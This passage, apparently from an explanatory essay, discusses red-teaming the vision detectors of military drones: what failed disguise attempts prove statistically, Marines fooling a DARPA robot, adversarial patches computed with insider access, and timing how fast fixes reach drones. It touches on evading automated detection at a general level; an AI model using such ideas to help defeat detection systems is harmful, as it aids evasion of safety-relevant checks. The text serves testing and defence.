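A successful red-team attack proves that a flaw exists and gives developers the examples they need to repair it before any drone is lost. If 60 independent attempts with one kind of disguise all fail, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5%, but they have learned almost nothing about disguises they didn't try. The eight Marines' success in getting past DARPA's robot suggests that a red team should include people who know nothing about software and have time to experiment.

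Red teams usually have more access than an enemy would, including the detector's parameters, so it is more reassuring when they fail to fool it. When they succeed, the result is harder to interpret, because an enemy who has only wreckage might not be able to compute the same adversarial patch. Testers can check whether an attack depends on the extra access by giving one team the parameters and letting another see only where the drones dive.

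Exercises can also test the update process. A red team could introduce a new disguise without warning, then record how many days pass before someone notices, before developers release a repair and before the last drone has it. Armies have not published these delays from the war. The delays would probably be shorter in an exercise, because participants expect something to go wrong.
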